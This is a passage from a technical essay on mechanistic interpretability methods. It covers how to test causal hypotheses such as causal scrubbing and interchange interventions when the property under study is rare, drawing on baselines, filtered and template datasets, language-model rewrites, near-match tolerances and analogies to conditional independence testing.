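Let p be the share of inputs that have the property, and u the share of resampled pairs in which the intervention is not expected to change the output. If p is 50%, u is also 50%. If p is 1%, u is about 98%, and if p is 0.1%, u is about 99.8%. When the property is this rare, a researcher could choose an irrelevant activation and still report near-perfect accuracy. If all the pairs with no expected change succeed, the success rate on the other pairs is (accuracy − u)/(1 − u).

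Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) measured a baseline for this reason in *Interpretability at Scale*. They asked Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model, whether a price lay between two bounds, and tested four hypotheses about how it decides. The baseline, swapping activations along random directions, scored about 0.50 for the two hypotheses in which the model compares the price with one or both bounds. It scored about 0.60 for the other two, which involve the midpoint or treat the interval as a unit. They attribute the difference to how often the interventions flip the label.

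The first two hypotheses reached or exceeded the model's task accuracy of 0.85. The others peaked at about 0.72, which is 48% of the way from their baseline to 0.85. The gap between the two groups is clearer when scores are compared with their baselines than in the raw scores.

Pairs that are expected to leave the output unchanged are still useful for detecting side effects. For example, Muratore and Mathis include a task in which copying a city's continent should change the answer to a question about its continent, but not to one about its language. A network could pass every continent test even if the copying also changed its answers about language. Reporting the two success rates separately shows how often the intervention fails to change the continent and how often it wrongly changes the language.

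### How much careful pairing contributes

Muratore and Mathis separate the benefits of a curated list of pairs. In their study, Gemma 2 2B answers multiple-choice questions with four options. They train a method to find the directions that encode the position of the correct option, then score those directions by interchange intervention accuracy.

A curated list pairs each source with a base and gives the expected answer after the swap. When the researchers shuffled the sources among the bases, accuracy fell only from 91.40% to 90.06%. When the training target was the model's own answers instead of the list's, shuffling lowered accuracy only from 89.94% to 89.87%.

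The variety of sources mattered more. Accuracy fell by another 5.63 points, to 84.24%, when the sources came from the 108 prompts already used as bases instead of from the list's separate sources. Random pairing doesn't need a list, so the researchers could also train on all 383 eligible prompts. This brought accuracy back to 90.84%, close to the best result with curated pairs.

These figures come from one task and one layer of one model, and they measure how well a method learns which directions to swap, so they don't show that random pairs are enough to test a rare property. If each of the four positions is equally common, a change in position is expected for three quarters of random pairs, whereas for a property found in one input in a thousand, a change is expected for only about 0.2% of them. The finding about variety is more relevant to rare properties, and it is discouraging for a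 property with only one source.

It also helps to vary the bases, because testing a rare source on only one kind could miss a difference in how much the model relies on the activation. In the study, the researchers changed the option labels from letters to digits without retraining. When the source had digits and the base had letters, the base took on the source's position in 92% to 96% of pairs. When the source had letters and the base had digits, this happened in only 45% to 49%, although the model answered 95% of the digit-labelled questions correctly. The activation carried the position in both cases, but the model didn't rely on it alone when the base had digits.

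### Finding where a hypothesis works

Even a score well above its baseline can be hard to interpret. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether a hypothesis is mostly right or completely misleading when 70% of interventions succeed. They propose using different hypotheses for different inputs and leaving any remaining inputs to the trivial model. They measure a combination's strength as the share of inputs that have a nontrivial explanation. On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, single hypotheses explained at most half of the inputs with perfect accuracy, while one combination explained 75%.

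In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) use failed interventions to work out what a hypothesis is missing. They discard inputs that the model answers wrongly, then build a graph that connects two of the remaining inputs if the interventions between them succeed in both directions. They search this graph for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected, and train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

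Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to compute "(a and b) or c" in their simplest experiment. Each of the three conditions concerns whether two tokens in the prompt are the same or different, and each is true about half the time. The trained model was right 99.7% of the time. They began with the hypothesis that an activation represents the final answer. The accuracy of this hypothesis was nearly perfect at the last position, but only about 0.78 at an earlier position in layer 7.

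The search split the inputs almost exactly by whether "a and b" was true. When "a and b" was false, the interventions succeeded because the answer depended only on c. The activation seemed to represent only c, although the hypothesis was that it represented the whole answer.

Li and colleagues then added "a and b" to the hypothesis as a separate step, found an activation that partly matched it, and repeated the search. This time the inputs divided according to whether a was true. The model therefore seems to combine a and b first, then combine the result with c. It could have reached the same answers by computing "(a or c) and (b or c)", but the interventions didn't support that explanation.

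They also applied the method to prompts that list ten people, each filling a different container with a drink, and then ask who filled one of the containers. The hypothesis was that Gemma-2-2B-Instruct finds the person by storing the position of the relevant sentence. Only 24% of input pairs were connected, but the hypothesis worked well for the first three sentences and the last one, with most of the failures in the middle. Earlier researchers had found this pattern by checking each position, while the new method recovered it from the graph.

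A group with a high score can still be uninformative. In a third experiment, Li and colleagues tried to isolate the directions in Llama-3.1-8B that encode the language spoken in a city. Overall accuracy was 14.3%, but it was about 98% for each of the English-speaking and Spanish-speaking groups. They conclude that the directions distinguish a few major languages but don't represent language in general.

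A simpler possibility is that the directions have no effect. Swaps between two English-speaking cities would still succeed, because no change is expected, while swaps between cities with different languages would fail. The search would then pick out the languages with the most cities. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare the groups with those they get from random directions.

### When the missing branch is rare

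The score of 0.78 in the logic task is close to what a simple calculation predicts. Suppose the activation carries only c, but the hypothesis is that it represents the whole answer. Let q be the probability that "a and b" is true, independently of c. After an intervention, the two outputs are:

- predicted output = (a and b on the source) or (c on the source)
- network's output = (a and b on the base) or (c on the source)

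These differ only if c is false on the source and "a and b" is true on exactly one of the two inputs. The first condition has probability 1/2 and the second has probability 2q(1 − q). The interventions therefore fail with probability q(1 − q), and

accuracy = 1 − q(1 − q)

In the experiment, a and b are each true half the time, so q is 0.25 and the formula gives 0.81. The remaining difference from 0.78 could come from an imperfect choice of directions, since the calculation assumes that the swap transfers c perfectly and transfers nothing else.

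If "a and b" were true on only 1% of inputs, the same mistaken hypothesis would score 0.99. Testing only pairs where the hypothesis predicts a changed answer would barely help, because accuracy on those pairs would still be about 98.5%. But on pairs that differ in "a and b", half of the interventions fail regardless of q. Few random pairs differ in this way, so these failures barely lower the overall score.

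The search for groups could miss it too. When two inputs differ in "a and b", the interventions succeed in both directions only if c is true on both inputs, which has probability 1/4. The share of unconnected pairs is therefore

3/4 × 2q(1 − q) = 1.5q(1 − q)

This is 28% when q is 0.25, but only 1.5% when q is 0.01. Li and colleagues allow up to 2% of the pairs in a group to be unconnected, so that a few noisy results don't break up an otherwise consistent group. With that allowance, the search could put every input into one group if "a and b" were true for fewer than about 1 in 74 inputs.

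Listing the inputs with the most failures in the graph would still reveal the missing branch, provided that the sample included at least one input on which "a and b" is true. At q = 0.01, such an input would be unconnected to about three quarters of the others, while the remaining inputs would be unconnected to less than 1% on average.

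## Building a dataset in which the property is common

If a dataset contains too few inputs with a property, researchers can build another in which the property is common. The main ways to create new inputs are to fill in templates or have a language model write them. Another option is to filter a much larger collection of existing inputs. Each method also changes other things about the data.

### Filtering a larger collection

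Filtering starts with ordinary inputs and keeps the ones that pass a check. If one web page in 100,000 mentions a lighthouse, a researcher who wants 500 such pages has to search about 50 million. That is feasible when the check is a simple text search, because the researcher doesn't have to run the network on the pages that fail. The pages that pass are natural text, so they also include the things that usually appear with lighthouses, such as ships and storms.

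The larger collection is essential because filtering a dataset with two lighthouse texts adds no donors. It only gives those two texts more weight in the average loss.

A filter can also be too strict. If every remaining text mentions a lighthouse, the hypothesis that a node represents "mentions a lighthouse" allows any text to be swapped with any other, and so does the hypothesis that the node is unimportant. The test can distinguish these hypotheses only if the dataset also contains many texts without a lighthouse. The parenthesis dataset, for example, still contained mostly unbalanced strings after the researchers raised the share of balanced ones.

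Redwood Research filtered web text for its experiments on induction, the tendency to continue repeated sequences. Its two-layer model had eight attention heads in each layer and no feed-forward layers. The team wanted to explain two heads in the second layer that carry out induction, so it needed texts where induction is likely to help. It selected them by their last token:

1. For every pair of consecutive tokens A and B in the web text, calculate the loss from predicting B by how often it follows A in general.
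2. Adjust this prediction for the text so far. Each earlier A with B after it makes B more likely, and each earlier A with something else after it makes B less likely.
3. For each token A, average the two losses over all the pairs that start with it.
4. Put A on a list if the adjustment lowers its average loss by at least a small threshold.
5. Keep the texts that end in a token on the list, and have the model predict the next token.

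The adjustment adds β × (m − n) to the log-odds of B, where m is the number of earlier occurrences of A that were followed by B, n is the number that were not, and β sets the strength. For example, suppose β is 1 and B follows A 5% of the time in general. If A has occurred twice before and B followed both times, the probability of B rises to 28%. If something else followed both times, it falls to 0.7%.

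The team selected texts by their last token, regardless of which token came next. The dataset therefore includes texts on which induction gives the wrong answer, which allowed the team to study what determines when the model uses induction. If they had kept only the texts where B came next, the hypothesis that the heads always copy could have scored as well as the hypothesis that they copy selectively.

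An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position to determine where to attend, then copies a value from there. Under the simple hypothesis, the queries and values depend only on the token at their own position, and the keys depend only on a first-layer head that attends to the previous token.

On the selected texts, the model's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two heads' outputs came from another random text. The team scored each hypothesis by how much of this difference it recovered. This scale is much stricter than the usual one, which is based on shuffled answers. If the shuffled loss were 5, a model without useful induction heads would still score about 99% on the usual scale.

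| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also includes the first-layer heads' average attention to the current token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys also use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads left untouched for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| For queries, three of those heads treated as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
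| For keys, the previous-token head's attention matched by type of context | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The hypothesis that recovered 91% permits fewer swaps than the one that recovered 86%, because it leaves four heads untouched. The team was happy with the higher score but thought the hypothesis specified too little, so it moved on to the more specific version.

Almost all of these were free swaps, in which each text had one random partner that supplied every activation that was unimportant under the hypothesis. Only the last row involved a matched swap. The team sorted positions into two types by whether the previous-token head tends to behave unusually there (for example, just after "a" or "an"), and took the head's attention from a text with the same type at that position. With only two types, donor texts were easy to find. The filter gave induction more weight in the average, but these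 experiments didn't test whether filtering can supply donors for a rare property.

As the team pointed out, testing a hypothesis on part of a dataset is equivalent to testing a weaker hypothesis on all of it, one that applies only to that part. Under the weaker hypothesis, each excluded text has its own value at every node, so it can only be swapped with itself. The 86% score therefore doesn't measure how well the hypothesis describes the heads after other tokens. When the team measured the loss on all tokens, the hypotheses recovered less of it.

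### Filling in templates

A template is a sentence with slots that a program fills from lists of words. For indirect object identification (IOI), Rai and colleagues give the example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". With 100 names, 20 places and 20 objects, this sentence yields 100 × 99 × 20 × 20 inputs, or nearly four million. Each name is the right answer in 39,600 of them, and nobody has to label the inputs because the names the program fills in determine the answer.

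A template could also supply donors for the text with a first name in three places and a last name in three others, but it would need slots besides those for the names. If only the names varied, a text's only match would be itself. Ten more slots with two options each would provide 1,024 texts for every pair of names.

A template keeps everything outside the slots the same, so swaps can't show how the model recognises that the next word should be a name. The wording can also make two properties always occur together. In the example, the right answer is always the second word, so a part of the network that copies the second word would pass the same matched swaps as one that finds the name mentioned only once. Adding a second template with the names in the opposite order would distinguish them.

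A researcher from the original IOI study later used causal scrubbing to test the study's circuit for GPT-2 small. Paths outside the circuit received their activations from a sentence with the same template but random names. The score was again the percentage of the model's preference for the correct name that the circuit recovered.

In the first test, every path in the circuit could pass through any of the feed-forward layers, which the original study hadn't tried to explain. The average score was 50%, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points. The second test allowed far fewer paths through those layers, and the average fell to 22%, with a standard deviation of 64 points.

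The original evaluation used mean ablation and gave 87%. With 100 samples, the standard errors of the new averages are about 6 points, so chance doesn't explain the gap. The researcher suggested that resampling does more damage than mean ablation here, and that causal scrubbing is stricter because it preserves only particular paths. The original evaluation preserved whole components, including connections between them that weren't part of the explanation.

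The researcher still thought the circuit was probably one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, but concluded that many other paths matter too. Shlegeris later called the results mediocre in the discussion of Redwood Research's post. The researcher didn't know why the scores varied so much, but suspected that different names trigger different structures inside the model. If so, the result depends on both the template and the list of names.

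Evidence is mixed on how much the wording matters. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* compared circuits for individual prompts and found that different templates for the same task trigger different circuits. Because there are unlimited possible templates, the paper suggests that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found much less sensitivity in models that rate sentences. On one task, the circuits for the original and reworded instructions had a 74.9% overlap in their connections. Circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped only 65% to 70%, so the new wording made no more difference than a new sample. The disagreement may arise partly because this comparison used circuits from whole sets of prompts, which average out differences between individual prompts.

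A mechanism found with a template can also operate on sentences that don't fit the template. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used 400 pairs of phrases such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" to study how a model chooses between "is" and "are". In a model with a billion parameters, they narrowed the main pathway down to 18 neurons and one attention head. The same circuit generalised to other sentence structures and to examples from Wikipedia. This is good evidence that the mechanism is general, because the Wikipedia examples didn't share the template's wording.

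### Asking a language model to write the inputs

A language model can write inputs that would be hard to produce from a template. It can also rewrite an existing text to add or remove a property, ideally without changing anything else. If nine attempts in ten succeed and the researcher can recognise the failures, each usable input takes about 1.1 attempts on average, whereas filtering existing texts for a property found in one in a thousand means checking about 1,000 texts for each usable input.

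Rewrites often change more than the researcher asked for. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score the answers of other language models. They asked a language model to change one attribute of a text, such as its sentiment, and nothing else. GPT-4o was generally good at changing the sentiment of film reviews, but it also corrected typos nearly every time. Rewrites can also change a text's tone and length.

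To measure the side effects, Reber and colleagues reversed the change with a second rewrite. If only the sentiment had changed, the scores should have returned to their original distribution, but they didn't. This shows that the rewrites had side effects on average, but it doesn't show what share of rewrites changed only the sentiment.

They correct for this by comparing the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Suppose a positive review with typos scores 5, a negative tone lowers the score by 3 and correcting the typos raises it by 1. The first rewrite makes the tone negative but also corrects the typos, so it scores 3, and comparing it with the original makes the tone appear to lower the score by only 2. The second rewrite restores the positive tone but not the typos, so it scores 6, and comparing it with the first gives the correct difference of 3.

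They prove that this works if the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their effect on the score simply adds to that of the intended change. The second condition may well fail inside a neural network, where features can interact.

A similar approach could help with causal scrubbing. If a language model wrote all the lighthouse texts and the others came from the web, a researcher couldn't use matched swaps to tell whether a node detects lighthouses or polished prose. The researcher could instead start with ordinary texts, have the model add a lighthouse to each, and then have it remove the lighthouse from each result. If the dataset contained only these two sets of rewrites, the texts with and without lighthouses would be about equally polished.

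Scattered mistakes can make a true hypothesis fail, unlike a side effect common to all the rewrites, which can make a false one pass. If 5% of the supposed lighthouse texts don't mention a lighthouse, then 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, of the swaps among them pair a real lighthouse text with a false one. If each of these swaps raises the loss by 2, the average loss for this group rises by 0.19 even if the hypothesis is correct.

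Checking the rewrites reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. *VoirDire* (2026) uses rewrites to study which irrelevant features influence language models that act as judges. It warns that a rewrite can pass the checks and still alter relevant content or make other unintended changes. According to its analysis, the checks can miss some errors, as long as those errors have a small effect compared with the intended change.

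Checking the examples can also bias the dataset. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examines pairs of sentences in which only one is supposed to be grammatical. A model passes if it gives that sentence a higher probability. Native speakers don't always agree with the intended answer, so benchmark authors have to check the pairs. If they use a language model that shares the tested model's preferences, it will tend to reject the pairs that the tested model gets wrong. In an interpretability test, this could remove the inputs on which a proposed mechanism fails.

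"Change nothing else" is sometimes ambiguous. *LIBERTy* (2026) distinguishes features that influence the property, which should stay fixed, from features that the property influences, which must be free to change when researchers want to measure the property's total effect. For instance, a rewrite that replaces a lighthouse with a windmill can keep the coast but must also remove the lighthouse keeper.

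Replacing a feature is often safer than removing it, because a stated alternative leaves the model less to infer. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) notes that a model may still infer a person's race from their name after a rewrite has removed any mention of race. Similarly, a story with a keeper and a foghorn might still suggest a lighthouse after the word is removed.

### Whether results carry over to other data

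Even small changes to a task can affect the result. Rai and colleagues made 32 versions of four tasks by varying their complexity, syntax or subject matter. For example, one IOI version might involve three people instead of two. They used 600 prompts from each version to find a circuit, then tested it on 200 prompts from another version. A circuit failed if it scored lower than that version's own circuit by more than the estimated sampling noise. The table combines the results for three models:

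| Task | Pairs of versions | Circuits work in both directions | In one direction | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

When a circuit works in only one direction, one version's mechanism may include the other's, or the two may partly overlap. In the most common outcome, therefore, a researcher's choice of version would determine whether the circuit covered both.

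*Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) compared artificial and natural data in protein language models, which predict missing amino acids. Many proteins contain a segment that occurs twice, sometimes with mutations, and a model can fill a gap in one copy by using the other. The datasets were random sequences with two identical copies of a segment, natural proteins with identical copies, and natural proteins whose copies differed at up to half of their positions. ESM-3 was right at least 99% of the time on identical copies, whether random or natural, but only 79% of the time on mutated ones.

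The circuit for mutated copies worked on all three datasets, but the circuits for identical copies didn't fully recover the model's performance on mutated ones. The circuit for mutated copies was also larger, with about 17% of the model's components compared with 14%. A researcher who used only random sequences would have found much of the mechanism but missed parts the model needs to handle natural variation.

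The choice of replacement activations mattered less. To find each circuit, Pomerants and colleagues took these activations from the same sequence after corrupting the copy without the gap in one of four ways: replacing its amino acids with similar ones, replacing half of them with dissimilar ones, shuffling them or masking them. The circuits differed in size but shared a core, and they performed comparably when tested with the other types of corruption. Of the important neurons found using similar amino acids, 83% also appeared with shuffling.

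Corruption did more damage on random sequences than on natural ones, which suggests that natural proteins contain other clues to the missing amino acid. For mutated copies, the researchers kept only natural proteins on which the model's average accuracy was above 80%. ESM-3 was right only 45% of the time when the copies had at most ten amino acids and differed at 25% to 50% of positions, so we can probably learn little about such cases from the results.

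Rarity by itself may make less difference than these changes to the task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studied how models copy tokens that were common or rare in their training data. Each input had five tokens, a target, ten other tokens and the first five again, and the model had to predict the target next. Four datasets each used tokens from a single frequency band, and a control dataset drew from all four bands in proportion to their natural frequencies. Together, the bands covered roughly a 150-fold range. The researchers could therefore generate as many inputs with rare tokens as they needed. They extracted three circuits per dataset from each of five models, 75 in total.

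The circuits for different bands contained somewhat different connections, but these functioned in much the same way. The researchers started with the connections common to all five datasets and added those found for only one. On average, this raised accuracy on the other datasets by 81% to 97% as much as on the dataset the added connections came from, depending on the model. In the four larger models, the researchers also copied activations from inputs in one band into inputs from another, and the model gave the answer to the source input at least 94% of the time.

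Circuits found on rare tokens transferred better to common tokens than circuits found on common tokens did to rare ones, by 4.7 to 20.4 percentage points. In the largest model, the rare-token circuits reached 92.1% accuracy on common tokens, while the common-token circuits reached 71.7% on rare ones. The researchers attribute this to the larger size of the rare-token circuits. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, the common-token circuits transferred better in four of the five models. These results are fairly strong evidence against a separate copying mechanism for rare tokens, but a circuit found on common tokens can still omit connections that help with rare ones.

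The researchers also had too few suitable tokens at the rare end. They used only lowercase words and matched their lengths across frequency bands, since rare words tend to be longer and are more often capitalised. This left 703 tokens in each of the four main bands. A fifth, rarer band had only 97 lowercase words, so they analysed it separately. Because of this matching, the main results concern frequency itself and may not cover all the other ways rare words are unusual.

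Results also look more consistent when the components are coarse. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* looked for components that were important in at least half of a task's examples. With one method, these made up a median of 88.6% of an individual example's circuit for attention heads and feed-forward blocks, but only 3.9% for individual neurons. However, removing the heads and blocks found for another task did about as much damage as removing the task's own. Finding the same heads and blocks in two datasets is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the same mechanism for both.

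A constructed dataset can also leave out the inputs on which a mechanism matters most. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small models to classify strings of parentheses. Every training string was either balanced or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a model could classify them all correctly just by counting. They then tested the models on strings with equal numbers of each in the wrong order, such as "())(", which a model should reject if it has learned the nesting rule.

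The researchers forced every attention head to attend equally to all earlier positions. Accuracy on the familiar types of string fell by only 0.6% on average, but the effects on unfamiliar strings were substantial. The two changes in accuracy were only weakly correlated across models (0.24). On the unfamiliar strings, accuracy fell in models with heads that consistently focused on nesting errors and rose in models with heads that focused on the error-free positions instead.

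Anyone who tested only the familiar strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. This is an extreme case, because the unfamiliar type never occurred in training, whereas a model has usually seen at least a few inputs with a rare property. Li and colleagues suggest that backup mechanisms may compensate for the damage on familiar data but become unreliable elsewhere. Testing 1,000 unfamiliar strings was enough to reveal the difference, but the researchers had to know which type of string was missing from training.

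## Accepting near matches or computing the replacement

If a property is a continuous quantity, such as the brightness of an image, every input can lack a partner, even in a dataset built around that property. A matched swap needs two inputs with exactly the same value, and hardly any two images have exactly the same brightness, though many are close. Suppose 1,000 inputs have random values between 0 and 1, recorded to six decimal places. About 99.95% of draws then return the reference input itself, so almost any hypothesis about the property passes.

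Redwood Research lists the requirement that every swap be perfectly permissible as a limitation of causal scrubbing. It calls this an inconsistency in the method, because the researchers accept hypotheses that don't perfectly preserve performance.

Rounding the values is an easy but arbitrary fix. With bins 0.1 wide, 0.401 matches 0.499, but 0.499 doesn't match 0.501. A researcher can instead accept any donor with a nearby value, or calculate the replacement activation from the value, which removes the need for a matching donor.

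### A distribution over swaps

Redwood Research did some work on a generalised version of causal scrubbing, in which a hypothesis gives each swap a probability instead of permitting or forbidding it. For a continuous property, the probability could fall smoothly as the difference between the donor's value and the reference input's value grows. With a Gaussian of standard deviation 0.01, a donor that differs by 0.01 would be 61% as likely as an exact match, and one that differs by 0.03 about 1% as likely. Ordinary causal scrubbing is the special case in which all exact matches are equally likely and all other swaps have zero probability.

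Hypotheses of this kind can change by small amounts, so we can search for good ones by gradient descent. But if the search only rewards preserved performance, it can narrow the curve until every input is swapped only with itself. The search would also need to reward varied swaps, for example through the entropy budget that Redwood proposed for ordinary hypotheses.

Redwood left several conceptual problems open and names one of them, how to combine two hypotheses. In the ordinary version, the combination permits a swap only if both hypotheses do. With probabilities, several rules are possible. Suppose one hypothesis gives a swap a weight of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.5. Multiplying the weights gives 0.3, but multiplication would also turn 0.6 into 0.36 when a hypothesis is combined with itself, which adds nothing new. Taking the smaller weight avoids this, but then a donor that is slightly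 off on both properties can count the same as one that is off on only one. The choice matters because Redwood's adversarial scheme adds a second hypothesis to the first.

### What a tolerance gains and costs

The simplest distribution makes every donor within a fixed tolerance t equally likely. If N inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, an input away from the ends has about N × 2t donors. With 1,000 inputs and a tolerance of 0.01, that is about 20 donors.

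If a hypothesis requires a near match on three independent properties of this kind, the expected number of partners is

N × (2t)³ = 1,000 × 0.02³ = 0.008

Fewer than one input in a hundred then has any partner. It would take 2.5 million inputs to give each of them 20.

A wider tolerance finds more partners but also makes the matches worse. Suppose the loss can change by 5 for each unit of the property. A donor that is off by 0.01 can then raise the loss by 0.05 even if the hypothesis is exactly right. The table shows both effects for 1,000 inputs, assuming that each of the three properties affects the loss equally strongly:

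| Tolerance | Partners, one property | Largest rise from mismatch, one property | Partners, three properties | Largest rise from mismatch, three properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2 | 0.005 | 0.000008 | 0.015 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.008 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 0.5 | 8 | 1.5 |

If the tolerance is too wide, a true hypothesis can look false because the swapped values don't match closely enough. Narrowing it too far leaves inputs being swapped with themselves, which hides the errors of a false hypothesis. Repeating the test at several tolerances, with self-swaps excluded, can help distinguish a false hypothesis from the effect of mismatch. If the loss rises by 0.10, 0.05 and 0.025 at tolerances of 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01, the rise is shrinking towards zero and mismatch probably explains it. If the rise levels off at 0.3 as the tolerance narrows, the hypothesis is probably wrong.

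Accepting near matches only works if the loss changes gradually with the property, and in Redwood's parenthesis classifier it doesn't. A string of 40 parentheses can be balanced if 20 of them are opening ones, but not if 21 are. These proportions, 0.5 and 0.525, would match under a tolerance of 0.03, although the difference can reverse the right answer. Because the model is confident, a reversed answer adds about 11 to the loss.

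Accepting near matches solves the problem of continuous values where inputs are plentiful, but it does little for a rare, isolated value. If 999 inputs lie between 0 and 0.5 and one lies at 0.9, that input has no match until the tolerance reaches 0.4, and at that tolerance mismatch alone could add 2 to the loss.

A fixed tolerance also makes the algorithm draw some inputs more often than others, because inputs near the ends of the scale have fewer neighbours. Exact matching draws every input in the dataset equally often. With evenly spread values and a tolerance of 0.01, the algorithm draws an input at 0 about 31% less often than average, and one at 0.01 about 19% more often. A hypothesis can correct this by making each swap exactly as likely as its reverse.

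### The same problem in statistics

Statisticians face a similar difficulty when they test conditional independence. X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if X gives no further information about Y once Z is known. Among children, for example, shoe size and vocabulary rise together, but possibly only because both rise with age. To test this, a statistician can shuffle shoe sizes among children of the same age and check whether the link with vocabulary changes. In a matched swap, the claimed property corresponds to age, the activation to shoe size, and the correct answer to vocabulary.

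If the statistician records age precisely enough, no two children match. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that no test can overcome this problem without further assumptions. Suppose X, Y and Z have a continuous joint distribution, and a test rejects conditional independence with probability at most α under every such distribution where it holds. Then the test also rejects with probability at most α under every such distribution where it does not hold. If α is 5%, the test detects a real dependence at most 5% of the time, however large the sample.

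This is because the later decimal places of Z could encode X almost completely, in which case X would add no information beyond Z. We can't rule this out from a finite sample in which no value of Z repeats, so a test that is guaranteed to limit false alarms must always allow for it.

Smoothness assumptions rule out such cases. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Kim et al., 2021) studies tests that shuffle X among samples with similar values of Z, usually by dividing Z into bins. It shows that any valid test has limited power when samples rarely share a value of Z. It also identifies classes of smooth distributions on which local shuffling controls the false alarm rate for any bin-based statistic, and shows that the method can achieve the best possible power in some cases.

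A follow-up with the same main title, *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026), gives the intuition. Binning replaces the distributions of X and Y at each value of Z with their averages over a bin. If these distributions change only slightly within a bin, averaging nearly preserves conditional independence. For example, suppose X and Y each equal Z plus independent noise. They are independent given Z, but within a bin of width w their covariance is w²/12, because both tend to rise with Z. The covariance is about 0.003 for bins 0.2 wide and a hundred times smaller for bins 0.02 wide. Larger samples need finer bins because the test can then detect smaller spurious links.

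Kim and colleagues also propose a test that shuffles within narrow bins but calculates its statistic over wider ones. Using two bin sizes makes the test valid for less smooth distributions with little loss of power. Scrubbing could similarly restrict donors to close neighbours and pool the results over a wider range of values, but isolated inputs would still have no donors.

The comparison fails because a statistician only observes the children, whereas an interpretability researcher can intervene on the network. Nobody can change the size of a child's feet to see whether the child's vocabulary changes, but a researcher can give the network any activation and run it again. The researcher can also measure how sharply the loss responds to a small change instead of assuming that it responds smoothly. The hardness theorem therefore does not limit what such experiments can show.

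When intervening, the researcher can insert any list of numbers into the network, but still has to know which list represents a brightness of 0.7.

### Calculating the activation from the property

One answer is to write a formula for the activation. Redwood Research describes this as especially useful for hypotheses about numerical quantities. The researcher proposes a function φ that predicts a component's activation, then splits the actual activation into two parts:

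activation = φ(property) + residual

The residual is the difference between the original and the formula's prediction, so the two parts add up to the original and the model behaves exactly as before. Under the hypothesis, only the predicted part matters, so the residual can come from any other input.

Redwood used this in its parenthesis classifier for head 0.0, an attention head that is supposed to measure p, the proportion of opening parentheses from its position to the end of the string. An attention head outputs a weighted average of what it reads. If this head gives equal attention to every parenthesis from its own position onwards, then

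φ(p) = p × v(open) + (1 − p) × v(close)

where v(open) and v(close) are the head's average contributions from an opening and a closing parenthesis. The two point in almost exactly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.995 (−1 would be exact), so the predicted activation moves along a nearly straight line as p changes.

Suppose the activation is a single number, with contributions of 2 and −2. A string with p = 0.9 then has a predicted activation of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6. If its actual activation is 1.7, its residual is 0.1. If the test swaps in a residual of −0.05 from an unrelated string, the replacement is 1.6 − 0.05 = 1.55.

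A matching donor would add nothing to the predicted part, because every string with the same p has the same φ(p). The test resamples only the residual, which can come from any string in the dataset. This helps when a value is rare. If coin flips determine each parenthesis, only about one in 12 million strings of 40 parentheses has exactly 36 opening ones, so such a string would almost certainly have no exact match in Redwood's 100,000 strings. The formula still gives a prediction for it, and the test can still fail on it.

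In the published experiment, the researchers took the predicted part from any string with the same yes-or-no result on the start-and-count test, without trying to preserve p exactly. The loss was 0.53, about the same as the 0.55 they got when they swapped the head's whole output under the same rule. This is good evidence that the formula captures what the later heads use, although the control with a random string had already recovered 84% of the loss, so even a useless formula should have come close to the measured 88%. The researchers also point out that the result adds no evidence that the head computes the right p for each string, because such errors would already have raised the loss in the earlier experiment.

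The prediction can also be another calculation by the model. Redwood used this approach in its induction experiments to treat three heads as attending only to the current token.

Redwood Research resamples the residual instead of setting it to zero, as it does with whole activations. But this can conceal errors that occur only on rare inputs, as one of Redwood's own examples illustrates. A single neuron handles two independent variables, x₁ and x₂, which are usually zero. The right answer is a weighted sum of their squares, but the model calculates

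(c·x₁ + d·x₂)² + e = c²·x₁² + d²·x₂² + 2cd·x₁x₂ + e

The term 2cd·x₁x₂ is interference between the variables. Redwood treats it as the residual and takes its value from random inputs, which leaves the average loss about the same. Suppose each variable is independently nonzero on 1% of inputs. Interference then occurs on one input in 10,000, when both are nonzero. After resampling, equally large errors occur just as often, but usually on inputs that had none before. The hypothesis explains the average loss, but the scrubbed model no longer shows which inputs the real model gets wrong.

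If both variables average zero, drawing the two halves of the interference term from different inputs would also halve its contribution to the average squared error and make the score misleadingly good. Redwood also warns that the approach only works if the error has no structure that the model uses. If another part of the model compensates for the interference, the hypothesis has to include that compensation too.

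### Explicit maps in both directions

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, require explicit maps for every step of an explanation. An abstraction map turns the network's activations into values that a person can understand, and a concretization map turns such values back into activations. An explanation is valid to within ε if four conditions each hold for at least a share 1 − ε of inputs, at every step:

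- the network's activation, converted into a value, equals the value that the explanation calculates from the input;
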